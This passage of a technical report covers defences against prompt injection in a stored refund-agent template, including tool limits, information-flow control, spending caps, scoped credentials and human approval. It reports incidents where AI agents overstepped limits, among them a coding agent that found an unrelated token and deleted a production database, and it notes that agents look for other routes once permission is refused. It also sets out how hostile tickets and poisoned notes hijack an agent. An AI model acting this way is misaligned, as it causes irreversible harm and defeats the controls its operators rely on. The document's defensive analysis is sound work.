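The reviewer counts exposed records separately. Each lookup returns one record, so a run can expose 40 records if the agent makes one lookup per ticket. If the agent can make any number of lookups, it could look up every customer and email the results, which would expose all 50,000 records.

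| Assumption | Money lost | Amplification factor for money | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | $500 | 1 | 1 |
| One refund and one lookup per ticket, one run | $20,000 | 40 | 40 |
| The same for seven runs | $140,000 | 280 | Up to 280 |
| Any number of calls | No bound | No bound | Up to 50,000 |

The last row applies here because nothing in the template enforces one refund per ticket. If the agent made one refund every ten seconds for eight hours overnight, it would make 2,880 refunds totalling $1.44 million. This figure isn't an upper bound, because the total would be higher if the software ran faster. The payments would eventually stop when the shop's bank balance ran out, but that isn't an acceptable security control.

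The number of tickets isn't fixed either. Someone who files 360 extra tickets raises n from 40 to 400, and the one-night loss at one refund per ticket rises to $200,000. So the reviewer should record that the $20,000 figure assumes 40 tickets and one refund per ticket, and that without those assumptions the loss is unbounded.

The number of records is finite, so leaks don't always add up from night to night as money losses do. If all 50,000 records leak on the first night, the total after seven nights is still 50,000. At one lookup per ticket, the seven-night total is 280 only if the agent looks up a different customer each time.

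The money figures are gross losses, because the shop can't know in advance how many wrong refunds it would recover. A reviewer who wants to subtract recoveries should have evidence from past mistakes and show the gross figure as well.

The amplification factor also needs the maximum dollar loss beside it. A template that issues $5 vouchers and could issue 1,000 of them has a factor of 1,000 but a maximum loss of only $5,000. The refund template has a factor of 40 but a maximum loss of $20,000. Rahman and colleagues use a similar ratio, which divides the total deviation from a clean run by the deviation in the attacked agents alone. That ratio can also be large because the starting harm was tiny.

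### How estimates go wrong

Some estimates fail because they combine unlike harms into one score. Suppose one version of the refund template could lose $20,000 and expose 40 records, while another could lose $2,000 and expose 5,000 records. If the reviewer values each record at $1, the totals are $20,040 and $7,000, and the second version looks safer. At $10 a record, the totals are $20,400 and $52,000, and the first looks safer. The ranking reverses at about $3.63 a record, and few organisations could justify a value that precise.

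*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging agents' actions, avoids this problem by rating dimensions such as scale, sensitivity and reversibility separately. Permanently deleting unimportant temporary files, for example, rates high on irreversibility and low on sensitivity. A decision-maker may still have to weigh money against privacy, but separate figures make that choice visible. If a company insists on a single score, the reviewer can at least report the weights at which the ranking changes.

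Weights that look objective can be arbitrary too. GuardedAct weights services by traffic, so a backup system that receives few requests gets almost no weight, even if losing it would be a disaster. By default, Rahman and colleagues give equal weight to a score from fixed rules and a score from AI observers, which is simple but still a choice about how far to trust each score.

Ignoring detection time can distort the result even more. The seven nights in the refund example are invented, and a real reviewer would have to justify the number. If the shop discovers wrong refunds only when it checks its accounts after 30 nights, the loss at one refund per ticket is $600,000. An estimate for one run would miss 97 per cent of that loss. The reviewer should ask who would notice the fault, from what evidence and how soon.

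People may notice damage late because the agent's own account is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. The paper also found that neither users nor agents could reliably recognise what a tool call had done to the files. This supports DamageFlow's approach of checking a system's actual state, and gives reason to doubt any detection time that relies on the agent reporting its own error.

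Damage can also continue after detection. *Airlock* (2026) describes a smart-home system in which a bad schedule entry contaminated an assistant's memory and led to unwanted commands to the lamps. Some of the commands that could still have been prevented began within seconds of the alert. At the busiest site, the 99th-percentile time to send a stop order was 2.3 seconds, and stopping only the original source would have left later effects running. At the refund shop, an employee might switch off the template but leave the notes page unchanged. The hostile instruction would then return as soon as the template restarted.

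An attack can also continue long after the agent has stopped. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tested agents that analyse databases and found that few successful hijacks reached the underlying computer. Those few were the most damaging, because they could create scheduled tasks that kept repeating the attacker's actions. In such a case, t in the refund formula has to cover the time until someone finds and removes the task.

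Small tests mislead reviewers who treat the worst observed result as the worst possible one. The tool filter in Owiredu-Ashley's study let through one L4 result in 55 runs. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from less than 0.1 per cent to almost 10 per cent. Without that one run, the defence might have appeared perfect on the severity scale as well.

Automated grading can miss the rare cases that matter most for a template. Owiredu-Ashley also used three language models to grade a sample of the runs, and their grades agreed closely with the program's overall. But they graded every L6 chain as L4, because they identified the worst single action and missed the escalation. The study contained only three such chains, so it can't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

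## Restricting which tool calls may follow which

All six routes through the refund template stay open because the agent can call any of its five tools at any time, whatever it has just read. Software outside the model can restrict this. The weakest restriction is a list of permitted tools, which takes minutes to add. The strongest tracks where every value came from and checks this before each consequential action, which closes more routes but also blocks more legitimate work.

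### A tool list for each template

Several template formats have a field for listing tools, but fields with similar names do different things. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code can use the tools listed in a skill's `allowed-tools` field without asking for permission, but "every tool remains callable". The user's general permission settings still govern the unlisted tools. The field therefore gives the agent more freedom rather than restricting it, and Anthropic warns that a skill in a shared project can use it to grant itself broad access.

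The `disallowed-tools` field removes tools until the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. In a chat, the agent could therefore still be following the template after it regains the forbidden tools. This doesn't happen in a scheduled run that receives no further messages. A rule in the permission settings can block a tool permanently.

A Traditional Chinese page in Anthropic's official documentation describes `allowed-tools` as limiting Claude to the listed tools and recommends it for security-sensitive workflows, which contradicts the English page. Testing whether a call to an unlisted tool goes through is safer than relying on either page.

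GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, the service that ran Cline's triage job. A workflow's author lists its tools at the top of a file, and a compiler turns the file into an Actions job with fixed permissions. GitHub's *Tools* describes lists that do forbid things.

| Field | What it does | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `allowed-tools` | Approves the listed tools in advance | Unlisted tools remain callable |
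| Claude Code, `disallowed-tools` | Removes the listed tools | The removal ends at the user's next message |
| GitHub, `bash` | Limits the shell to named commands or disables it | One wildcard allows every command |
| GitHub, `allowed` for the project tracker Jira | Permits only tools from a fixed read-only set | It covers Jira and nothing else |

The Jira list is the strictest of these because it is compulsory and the compiler rejects any workflow that names a Jira tool with write access. With the other lists, the agent may have more tools than the author named, because some are on by default and any imported component adds its own. A separate setting controls which code repositories the agent can open through its GitHub tools, and it defaults to all of them. It is therefore better to review the compiled workflow than the author's file.

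A list of allowed tools can also be specific to each task. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, then loses access to the rest. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack software. They counted 152 injected attacks carried out by an unprotected agent and 20 by the agent with the shortened list. Presumably most of the 20 used tools that the ordinary task also needed.

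The refund template needs all five of its tools, so an allowlist blocks none of the six pairs, though it would stop the agent from using a shell or browser that someone connects later. The shop could also give up the notes page, removing both the tool and the nightly loading. That would eliminate the four pairs that involve notes, leaving only the routes from tickets to refunds and from tickets to email. This is probably the easiest improvement available. If the shop wants to keep the notes, it needs a stronger limit.

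### Rules about order

A sequence rule permits a tool until a particular event occurs. For example, the harness might block outgoing messages once the agent has read untrusted text. The harness must track what the agent has read and refuse the call itself, because the model might not follow the rule.

In the refund template, a rule against any consequential action after an untrusted read would block all six pairs. But the notes page may contain a customer's words, so every run would start with its refunds, emails and notes blocked, which would make the template useless.

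Costa and colleagues tested a similar rule. Their harness marked the whole conversation as untrusted as soon as outside text entered it, and then blocked most consequential calls. With no attack under way, the share of Slack tasks that the agent completed fell from 93 to 20 per cent.

Narrower rules do less damage. For instance, after the agent opens a customer's record, the harness could allow email only to that customer until the next ticket. The shop would also have to clear the context between tickets, because otherwise the agent could include the record in a later reply to somebody else. Even then, the agent could save the record to the notes page one night and send it out the next, unless the rule also covers what the notes contain.

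### Rules based on what a tool does

A rule against sending data out fails if a tool that is supposed to write files also reports to a server somewhere. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, present a prototype that applies rules to a tool's effects, such as writing a file or contacting the network, instead of relying on its description. It works in four steps:

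1. A program analyses the tool's source code and lists every effect the tool could have.
2. Some effects depend on a value that exists only when the tool runs, such as a file's location. The tool's developer encloses each of these operations in a small sandbox that checks the value against the rules for that call.
3. The analysis confirms that the developer hasn't left out a sandbox or changed its settings.
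4. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the tool's effects with the current policy. It then refuses the call, allows it, or allows it within the sandbox's limits.

The policy can change during a session. In one test, an agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project. This is fine if the file contains ordinary settings but harmful if it contains a secret key, so a fixed rule would be wrong in one of the two cases. The prototype can hide the file or block the network once the session contains a secret.

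Adam and colleagues tried three such scenarios, each in an acceptable and a harmful version. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases, the code analysis without sandboxes in five, and a single fixed sandbox around all the tools in three. The fixed sandbox therefore did no better than having no protection, which allows every case and so is right in the three acceptable ones.

The system's own developers chose the six cases, so these are only a demonstration. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust and relies on someone supplying a correct policy. A full version would also need proof that a remote server is running the analysed code.

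This approach would close none of the refund template's six pairs. The refund tool contacts the payment service in the same way for $30 and for $500, and the email tool contacts the same mail server whoever the recipient is. But it could help check the inventory, because the code analysis would reveal a lookup tool that also sent customer data to its developer.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

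GitHub's product also splits each workflow in two. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in an isolated container without write permission or access to credentials, and it can only request changes. After the agent exits, other software checks the type and number of requests and removes unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job with its own credentials then makes the changes.

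By default, the list of permitted changes in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows an agent to post only one comment per run, and only on the item that started the run. Trusted software identifies that item unless the author lets the agent choose a target.

This design reduces what a hijacked agent can do, but the agent that read the hostile text still decides what to request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) acknowledges that an agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within the configured limits. If the refund shop copied the design, the agent would write refund requests and a payment job would check their form before paying them, but a request for $500 would pass that check. The design would close none of the six pairs, because free text and freely chosen amounts could still pass from the agent to the payment job.

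Splitting therefore works only if the shop restricts what can pass between the parts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that approach this goal, most of which suit stored workflows.

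In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this pattern for customer service chatbots. They also suggest context minimisation for these chatbots, which removes the customer's message from the context before the model writes its answer. A customer who tries to talk the model into a discount can then influence which offers the software looks up, but not how the model presents them.

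The map-reduce pattern best suits a template that works through a list. A separate model that cannot take harmful actions reads each document and returns an answer in a tightly restricted format, such as a number or a yes or no. A second stage combines the answers. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent collects invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An attacker can at most get a hostile file counted as an invoice, which they could also achieve by submitting a real invoice.

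The refund shop could apply the pattern by giving each ticket separately to a reader model with no tools, which returns an order number and a reason from a fixed list, such as "arrived damaged". Ordinary code then identifies the customer from the ticket's verified sender, checks that the order belongs to that customer, refunds the recorded price and sends a prepared reply. If the notes page holds only a count of each reason, no sentence from a ticket reaches it.

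The worst result that five of the six pairs can then produce is an unsuitable standard reply or a wrong count. In the sixth, from tickets to refunds, a hostile ticket can still make the reader choose "arrived damaged" for an undamaged item. But the ticket's writer could get the same result by lying, and the ticket can't affect the other 39. The maximum loss from one hostile ticket falls from $20,000 in a night to the price of an order that its writer really placed, assuming the code refunds each order only once.

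The shop would lose its personal replies, but the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, could restore them. It uses a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools, and a privileged model, which has the tools and never receives that text. The quarantined model drafts the reply, the privileged model refers to the draft only by a label, and ordinary software replaces the label with the draft when the email is sent. A hostile ticket could still distort the reply, but the reply would go only to the ticket's writer and could reveal only what the quarantined model had been given.

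### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Plan-then-execute is a looser pattern that lets the agent use tool results but not change its list of actions because of them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the model commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails John Doe. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can change anything in the body of the email.

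CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, replaces the list with a program, a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute. For the same request, the system works in this order:

1. The model writes a short program from the user's request, before any outside data arrives.
2. The program reads the calendar and stores the result under a name.
3. It passes the stored result to another model, which has no tools, to format the text.
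4. It emails the formatted text to the address that the user gave.

A program can express more than a list can, and it makes the path of each piece of data explicit. The content of the email can still be manipulated.

The developer of a stored template can write the program once and have someone review it, so a model doesn't need to write the plan each night. The order of the tool calls then has to be set in code, because an agent can depart from written instructions, as the SIGIL experiments showed.

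Suppose the refund shop fixes a plan for each ticket of one lookup, at most one refund, one reply and one note. The plan enforces the limits assumed in the earlier estimate, so a night with 40 tickets can cost at most $20,000 and expose at most 40 records.

But the plan closes none of the six pairs, because it includes all three consequential actions and the model still fills in their details after reading the ticket. The model can raise a $30 refund to $500, or look up the wrong customer and put that person's details in the reply. If it also fills in the address, the reply can go to anyone. Taking the address from the ticket doesn't solve this, because the attacker wrote the ticket and would receive the reply. The plan closes a route only by leaving out an action. If it left out the note, for example, tickets could no longer reach the notes page, and once staff had cleared the page, the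 three routes that start there would carry nothing.

Some tasks don't fit a fixed plan because the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls solves it whatever the data turn out to be. They sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand and found that a fixed sequence, with an isolated model to process text where necessary, would be enough for 95 per cent of the office tasks, 90 per cent of the travel tasks and just under 60 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks.

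### Tracking where every value came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data can affect anything important. In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, an integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the stricter labels apply. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

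A run under FIDES goes through these steps:

1. Each tool result arrives with labels on its fields. In a ticket, the verified sender might be trusted and the message untrusted.
2. FIDES puts any field that would make the conversation less trustworthy into a variable. The planning model sees the variable's name but not its content.
3. If the planning model needs something from the hidden text, it sends a question to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, which inherits the untrusted label.
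4. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without opening it. If it opens one, the conversation takes on the variable's label, and the rules may then block later calls.
5. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels of both the decision to make the call and the values in it.

The fifth step adds policies that a fixed plan lacks. One basic policy allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all the values passed to it are trusted. A second allows data to be sent only to people permitted to read it. Policies can also set different rules for different values in a call, for instance by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in its body.

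FIDES makes an exception for very small answers, because some tasks can't proceed without a decision based on untrusted text. The label also records the form of an answer, and a policy may allow a yes or no where it would block a sentence. A hostile email can still cause the wrong answer, but it can influence the plan only through that one choice.

In the refund template, the shop could require that the refund amount and the choice of customer for each lookup come from trusted sources, and that the email's recipient be allowed to read any record it contains. A ticket asking for $500 on a $30 order would then fail because the amount came from untrusted text. The agent also couldn't send a stranger someone else's record. A ticket could influence only whether the writer's own order is refunded and, to some extent, how the reply is worded.

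The other four pairs depend on whether the notes page stores labels with the text. If it does, FIDES can hide Monday's untrusted sentences from the planning model on Tuesday, and the notes can do no more than a ticket can. If the page stores plain text that the harness loads as trusted, all four routes are open again, and the policy engine will approve any tool call the notes cause.

Labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If the planning model writes $300 instead of $30 in a fully trusted conversation, the amount counts as trusted and the refund goes through. FIDES also assumes that the user and the stored instructions are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or an altered template.

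By the team's count, FIDES allowed 21 injections in the AgentDojo attacks with its policy checks off and none with them on. The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successful attacks with the checks on, but the team rejected all three after reviewing each case. Across all the agents tested, the rejected cases included calls that the policies had blocked, actions that the policies permitted, and attacks that only altered some text. Altered text might still matter to a shop whose customers rely on its emails.

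The result also depended on good labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of future attacks, and any field it wrongly marks as trusted gets no protection. The zero is good evidence that the enforcement works, but little evidence of how hard the labelling would be.

Even with perfect labels, FIDES misses one kind of leak, because it tracks the data an agent passes along but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emailed only customers with a fraud warning on their record, the arrival of an email would reveal the warning. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then do almost nothing visible to outsiders.

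### Information-flow control in a released product

GitHub has begun to use a simpler form of the idea. In March 2026 it was still planning to add controls in the coming months based on the role of a text's author and whether the source was public or private. The October specification, a working draft that documents released software, gives each run one of four integrity levels, from "merged" down to "none". The agent's stored memory has a separate branch for each level, and only runs at that level can write to it. This should stop a less trusted run from planting data for a more trusted one, as an attacker could do through Cline's build cache.

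GitHub labels whole runs, whereas FIDES labels individual values. In the refund template, every nightly run reads strangers' tickets, so labelling whole runs would give them all the same low level. They would then share the same notes, and Monday's hostile sentence would still reach Tuesday's agent.

### How much useful work the rules prevent

One objection is that strict rules break useful workflows. Figures from Costa and colleagues support this objection. They give the percentage of tasks that a GPT-4o-based agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

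| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Whole conversation becomes untrusted | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average across the four environments, the agent completed 84 per cent of the tasks without protection, 42 per cent under the blunt rule and 50 per cent with FIDES. Costa and colleagues emphasise the 8-point improvement over the blunt rule, but a company that has no protection today would be more interested in the 34-point loss relative to the unprotected agent.

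Most of that loss occurred even with the checks off, when no calls were blocked. FIDES still completed about 24 points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, largely because GPT-4o confused the variables or used them badly. The paper's introduction puts the loss from hiding data at only 6.3 per cent, which doesn't match its detailed GPT-4o results. Turning the checks on lowered completion by about 11 more points. The 24-point loss should shrink as models improve. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models are now old, so the table probably overstates the loss FIDES would cause today.

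FIDES blocks some tasks on purpose, so a better model won't recover them. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make it do. These tasks are safe to permit only if the file is shown to come from someone authorised to give those instructions.

The usual reply is that a template has narrower needs than a general assistant. AgentDojo tests an agent on a wide range of requests, while the refund shop knows in advance what its agent will do each night. The shop's developer can decide once which fields the agent needs and write code to handle hidden text, so the model doesn't have to manage variables. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. Their ten case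 studies show how to design such agents, but don't measure what share of legitimate work the designs would prevent.

The reply seems right for the parts of the refund job that hardly vary, such as checking an order and refunding its price. It's weaker for the tickets themselves, because customers write about whatever went wrong. Someone may report that half of a shared order arrived and the rest went to an old address, which fits no reason on a short list. The shop would have to pass such tickets to staff, and if they made up one in five, eight of the 40 would be waiting each morning.

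A rule can also do harm by stopping a sequence halfway. Adam and colleagues note that when a system blocks a late call, the effects of the earlier ones remain. In the refund template, the agent might email a customer to promise a refund that the policy engine then blocks. They suggest treating related calls as a single transaction, so that all of them take effect or none do. For the refund shop, the simplest version would be to prepare the refund, the reply and the note for each ticket, check all three, and only then carry out the first.

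## Capping, approving and undoing what a run can do

Even under strict rules about which calls may follow which, the refund agent can make a payment that the rules allow but the shop doesn't owe. So the shop also needs to limit how much a run can do and be able to stop or reverse actions that turn out to be wrong.

### Caps that count the whole run

The payment system's $500 limit applies to each refund separately, so it allows any number of them. A cap on the run limits their total. If the shop sets this cap at $1,000, the payment system refuses any refund that would take the night's total above that, whatever the agent has read. Refunds on an ordinary night total $480, which leaves $520 to spare.

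A shop can also cap calls, tickets, customer records and time, but each of these caps limits only what it counts, so only the money cap usefully limits the amount refunded. On an ordinary night the agent makes about 130 tool calls: one for each of the 40 tickets, 40 lookups, 40 replies, 12 refunds and a note. A cap of 200 calls would rarely interrupt normal work, but it would allow 200 refunds of $500, or $100,000. A one-hour limit would allow 360 refunds, or $180,000, at one refund every ten seconds. Caps on calls and time are still useful against an agent stuck in a loop, and a cap on tickets keeps a flood of fake ones from enlarging the run.

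The counter belongs in the payment system, or in a gateway that every tool call has to pass through, because an instruction in the template doesn't enforce a limit.

The counter should also reserve money before paying it out. Suppose the run has spent $600 and two $300 refund requests arrive at the same moment. If the gateway checks both against the old total, both pass and the run spends $1,200. If it reserves the first $300 before checking the second request, it refuses that one.

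The shop also has to decide when the counter resets. If it resets every time the template starts, each start allows another $1,000, whether a dishonest employee starts it again or the harness restarts it after a crash. A cap on each night's total across all runs prevents this.

Caps delay some legitimate refunds on busy nights. If a faulty product entitled 40 customers to $30 each, the agent would pay 33 of them under the $1,000 cap and leave seven for staff. An attacker could cause the same delay deliberately with a ticket that uses up the cap, since the agent could then pay no more refunds until the morning. For a shop, late refunds are much less harmful than an unlimited loss.

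### Budgets for delegated work

Agents often delegate parts of a job to other agents, which may delegate again. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a budget that follows the work down this chain. The organisation gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 for the harm its misuse could do. By default, 40 per cent of the score depends on how many people or systems would be affected, 40 per cent on how hard the harm would be to reverse, and 20 per cent on how sensitive the data is. The paper's example scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database.

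Each agent has a ceiling, and software outside the model keeps track of how much of it the chain has used. Muruaga defines an agent's maximal blast radius as a set of resources:

BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p)}

where:

- R(p) is the set of resources that agent p has permission to use
- blast(r) is the score of resource r
- β_max(p) is the agent's ceiling
- β_used(p) is the amount that the chain has already used.

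When an agent delegates, its sub-agent gets only the permissions that the parent has and the sub-agent's own role allows, so it can't reach any resource that the parent couldn't. The sub-agent's budget ceiling can't be higher than the parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against that ceiling, so the sub-agent never has more budget left than the parent. Muruaga proves both limits for a single delegation and extends them by induction to chains of any length.

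Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2. With 0.8 left, it can open a customer's record but can't access the production database. Muruaga's default reduces the ceiling by 30 per cent at each step, so the sub-agent's ceiling is 0.7. It inherits the 0.2 already used, so it has 0.5 left, which is enough for the team document but not for the customer's record.

The theorem assumes that the scores stay the same along the chain, that the count is cumulative and that the attacker can't tamper with the software that enforces it. It guarantees only that the set of reachable resources doesn't grow, and the set may not shrink if every agent has the same ceiling and permissions. The scores are also matters of judgement, and a sensitive database scored too low can remain within reach of every agent in the chain.

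Parallel branches can overspend without contradicting the theorem, because it compares each agent only with its parent. Suppose a refund run with a $1,000 cap has spent $400 and starts two sub-agents. Each inherits the record of $400 spent and has $600 left, which is no more than the parent had. But together they can spend $1,200 and take the night's total to $1,600. The shop can prevent this by making both draw on a single counter, or by dividing the $600 between them beforehand. Muruaga requires the software to update the budget in one indivisible step before each action, but this prevents overspending only if all the branches share that budget, so a reviewer has to check whether they do.

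Muruaga's system gave the expected result in all 99 of his test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps. It also blocked the third of three transfers when the budget allowed two. But an attack split across two sessions succeeded, because the system starts each session with an empty history.

He also tested the system on InjecAgent, a public benchmark of injected attacks. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but it allowed 60 per cent of the 510 attacks that do direct harm, because they needed only one permitted action. An unjustified $500 refund is an attack of this kind. A cap limits how many such refunds can be made, but preventing the first one requires a check on the amount or a person's approval.

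### Credentials that end with the run

A cap in one system doesn't help if the agent can find a credential that bypasses it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The original account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about 30 hours later.

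The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single call deleted the production volume and, according to Crane, all its backups. The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

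The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Railway confirms the token and the call.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes two of Crane's claims. Crane wrote that every token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies. Railway recovered the data, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed this. Even so, rental firms spent a Saturday serving customers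 without their booking records.

A credential limited to the run would have prevented the deletion. The agent couldn't have deleted the production volume if the domain token it found in the file had expired when that earlier job ended, or had covered only staging. A short lifetime isn't enough by itself, because the deletion took nine seconds and almost any token lasts longer than that.

It is safer still if the machine holds no credential for the agent to find. With Railway's newer MCP server, users sign in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may manage, and no token remains on disk. Abdelwahab claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". This seems too strong, since an agent could still misuse a permitted tool within a project the user chose.

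Backups also need a separate credential. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a database incident in which one fault could reach both the original data and the recovery data, and advises keeping the means of recovery where that fault can't reach it.

At the refund shop, software outside the agent could issue a new lookup credential each night. The credential would open only the records of customers with tickets in that run, and it would expire when the run ended. The software should build the list of customers from the tickets' verified senders, because otherwise a ticket could add other customers to the list by mentioning them. Someone who stole the credential could then open 40 records for a few hours, instead of 50,000 records for as long as the theft went unnoticed.

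### Where approval points belong

An approval point is most useful just before an action that is hard to reverse, once the agent has settled every detail. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage check. Fixed rules first block forbidden actions and then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For the refund template, the rules could block email to unknown addresses, allow refunds of up to $100 and send larger refunds to staff. On an ordinary night, staff would only need to review the $150 refund.

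The $100 threshold should apply to the total for an order, not to each call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses them permission. So an agent that can't pay $150 in one call might pay $75 twice, even without an attacker.

Each approval has to cover one exact action. In Muruaga's system, an approval works once and only for a particular action, target and set of values. An employee who approves a $150 refund for one customer therefore hasn't authorised a $500 refund, or a $150 refund for somebody else. A refusal also has to stop the action. Jarmak warns that if a review is only advisory, the software can still proceed after a rejection is recorded.

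If nobody answers, the agent should wait rather than go ahead, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. When a template runs at night, the $150 refund can wait until morning while the agent continues with the next ticket.

Many approval requests contain too little information for a sensible decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow the action. The Hitchhiker's Guide recommends showing a plain description of the action, whether it can be undone, and the steps that led to it.

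For the $150 refund, an employee would need to see the order's price, any earlier refunds, the customer's message and the account that will receive the money. The approval screen should take these facts directly from the shop's records, because an agent misled by a ticket may also write a misleading summary. For the notes page, the employee needs to see the complete new text and the ticket each addition came from.

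### How often people approve the wrong action

*Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Tests that include dangerous actions are more informative.

Hyrax, a blog that summarises Anthropic's data, reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent). They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used its data to justify making automatic review the default, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of manual review.

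*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with a preregistered analysis. Participants who answered prompts as they appeared approved 96 of the 238 actions (40 per cent) that went beyond the agent's task. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, permission rules that people wrote beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than answering prompts did, although the group that wrote rules had only 16 people.

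Testers missed about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's data, and participants in the experiment approved 40 per cent of the overreaching actions. A shop can't use either number as its own error rate, because the tasks differed and neither involved refunds. But both rates are so high that a worst-case estimate should assume the approver agrees to everything. The $1,000 cap would still apply, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

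Asking staff for fewer approvals should help. If they had to approve every consequential action on an ordinary night, they would make 53 decisions, covering 40 replies, 12 refunds and a note. The last of those decisions would fall in the range where Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in 20. With the $100 threshold and a review of the notes, staff would make only two decisions.

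Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of 290 reports of file damage partly to automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that stops asking because a user has always agreed could therefore remove a control the user still wants.

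Reviewing a whole list may work better than answering separate prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. The figure doesn't prove this, because plans may need changes more often than commands do, but it gives the shop some reason to try presenting the night's refunds together in the morning.

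### Dry runs, delays and rollback

In a dry run, the agent works as usual but the harness records each consequential call instead of carrying it out. Railway similarly collects changes to a customer's systems, shows how they differ from the current state and applies none until the user confirms. A dry run of the refund template would give staff a list of refunds and replies, with the night's total.

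After staff approve the list, ordinary software should carry out the recorded calls. If the harness ran the agent again instead, the model might make calls that staff had not approved.

With a delayed commit, the system accepts an action immediately but makes it final only later. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but its API, which the PocketOS agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Reviewing a template therefore means checking every route to an action, because a delay on one route doesn't protect the others.

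A delay only postpones the loss unless someone checks the pending actions before they take effect. If the refund agent prepares payments overnight and the payment system releases them at 10 a.m., staff who start at 9 a.m. have an hour to notice an unusual total.

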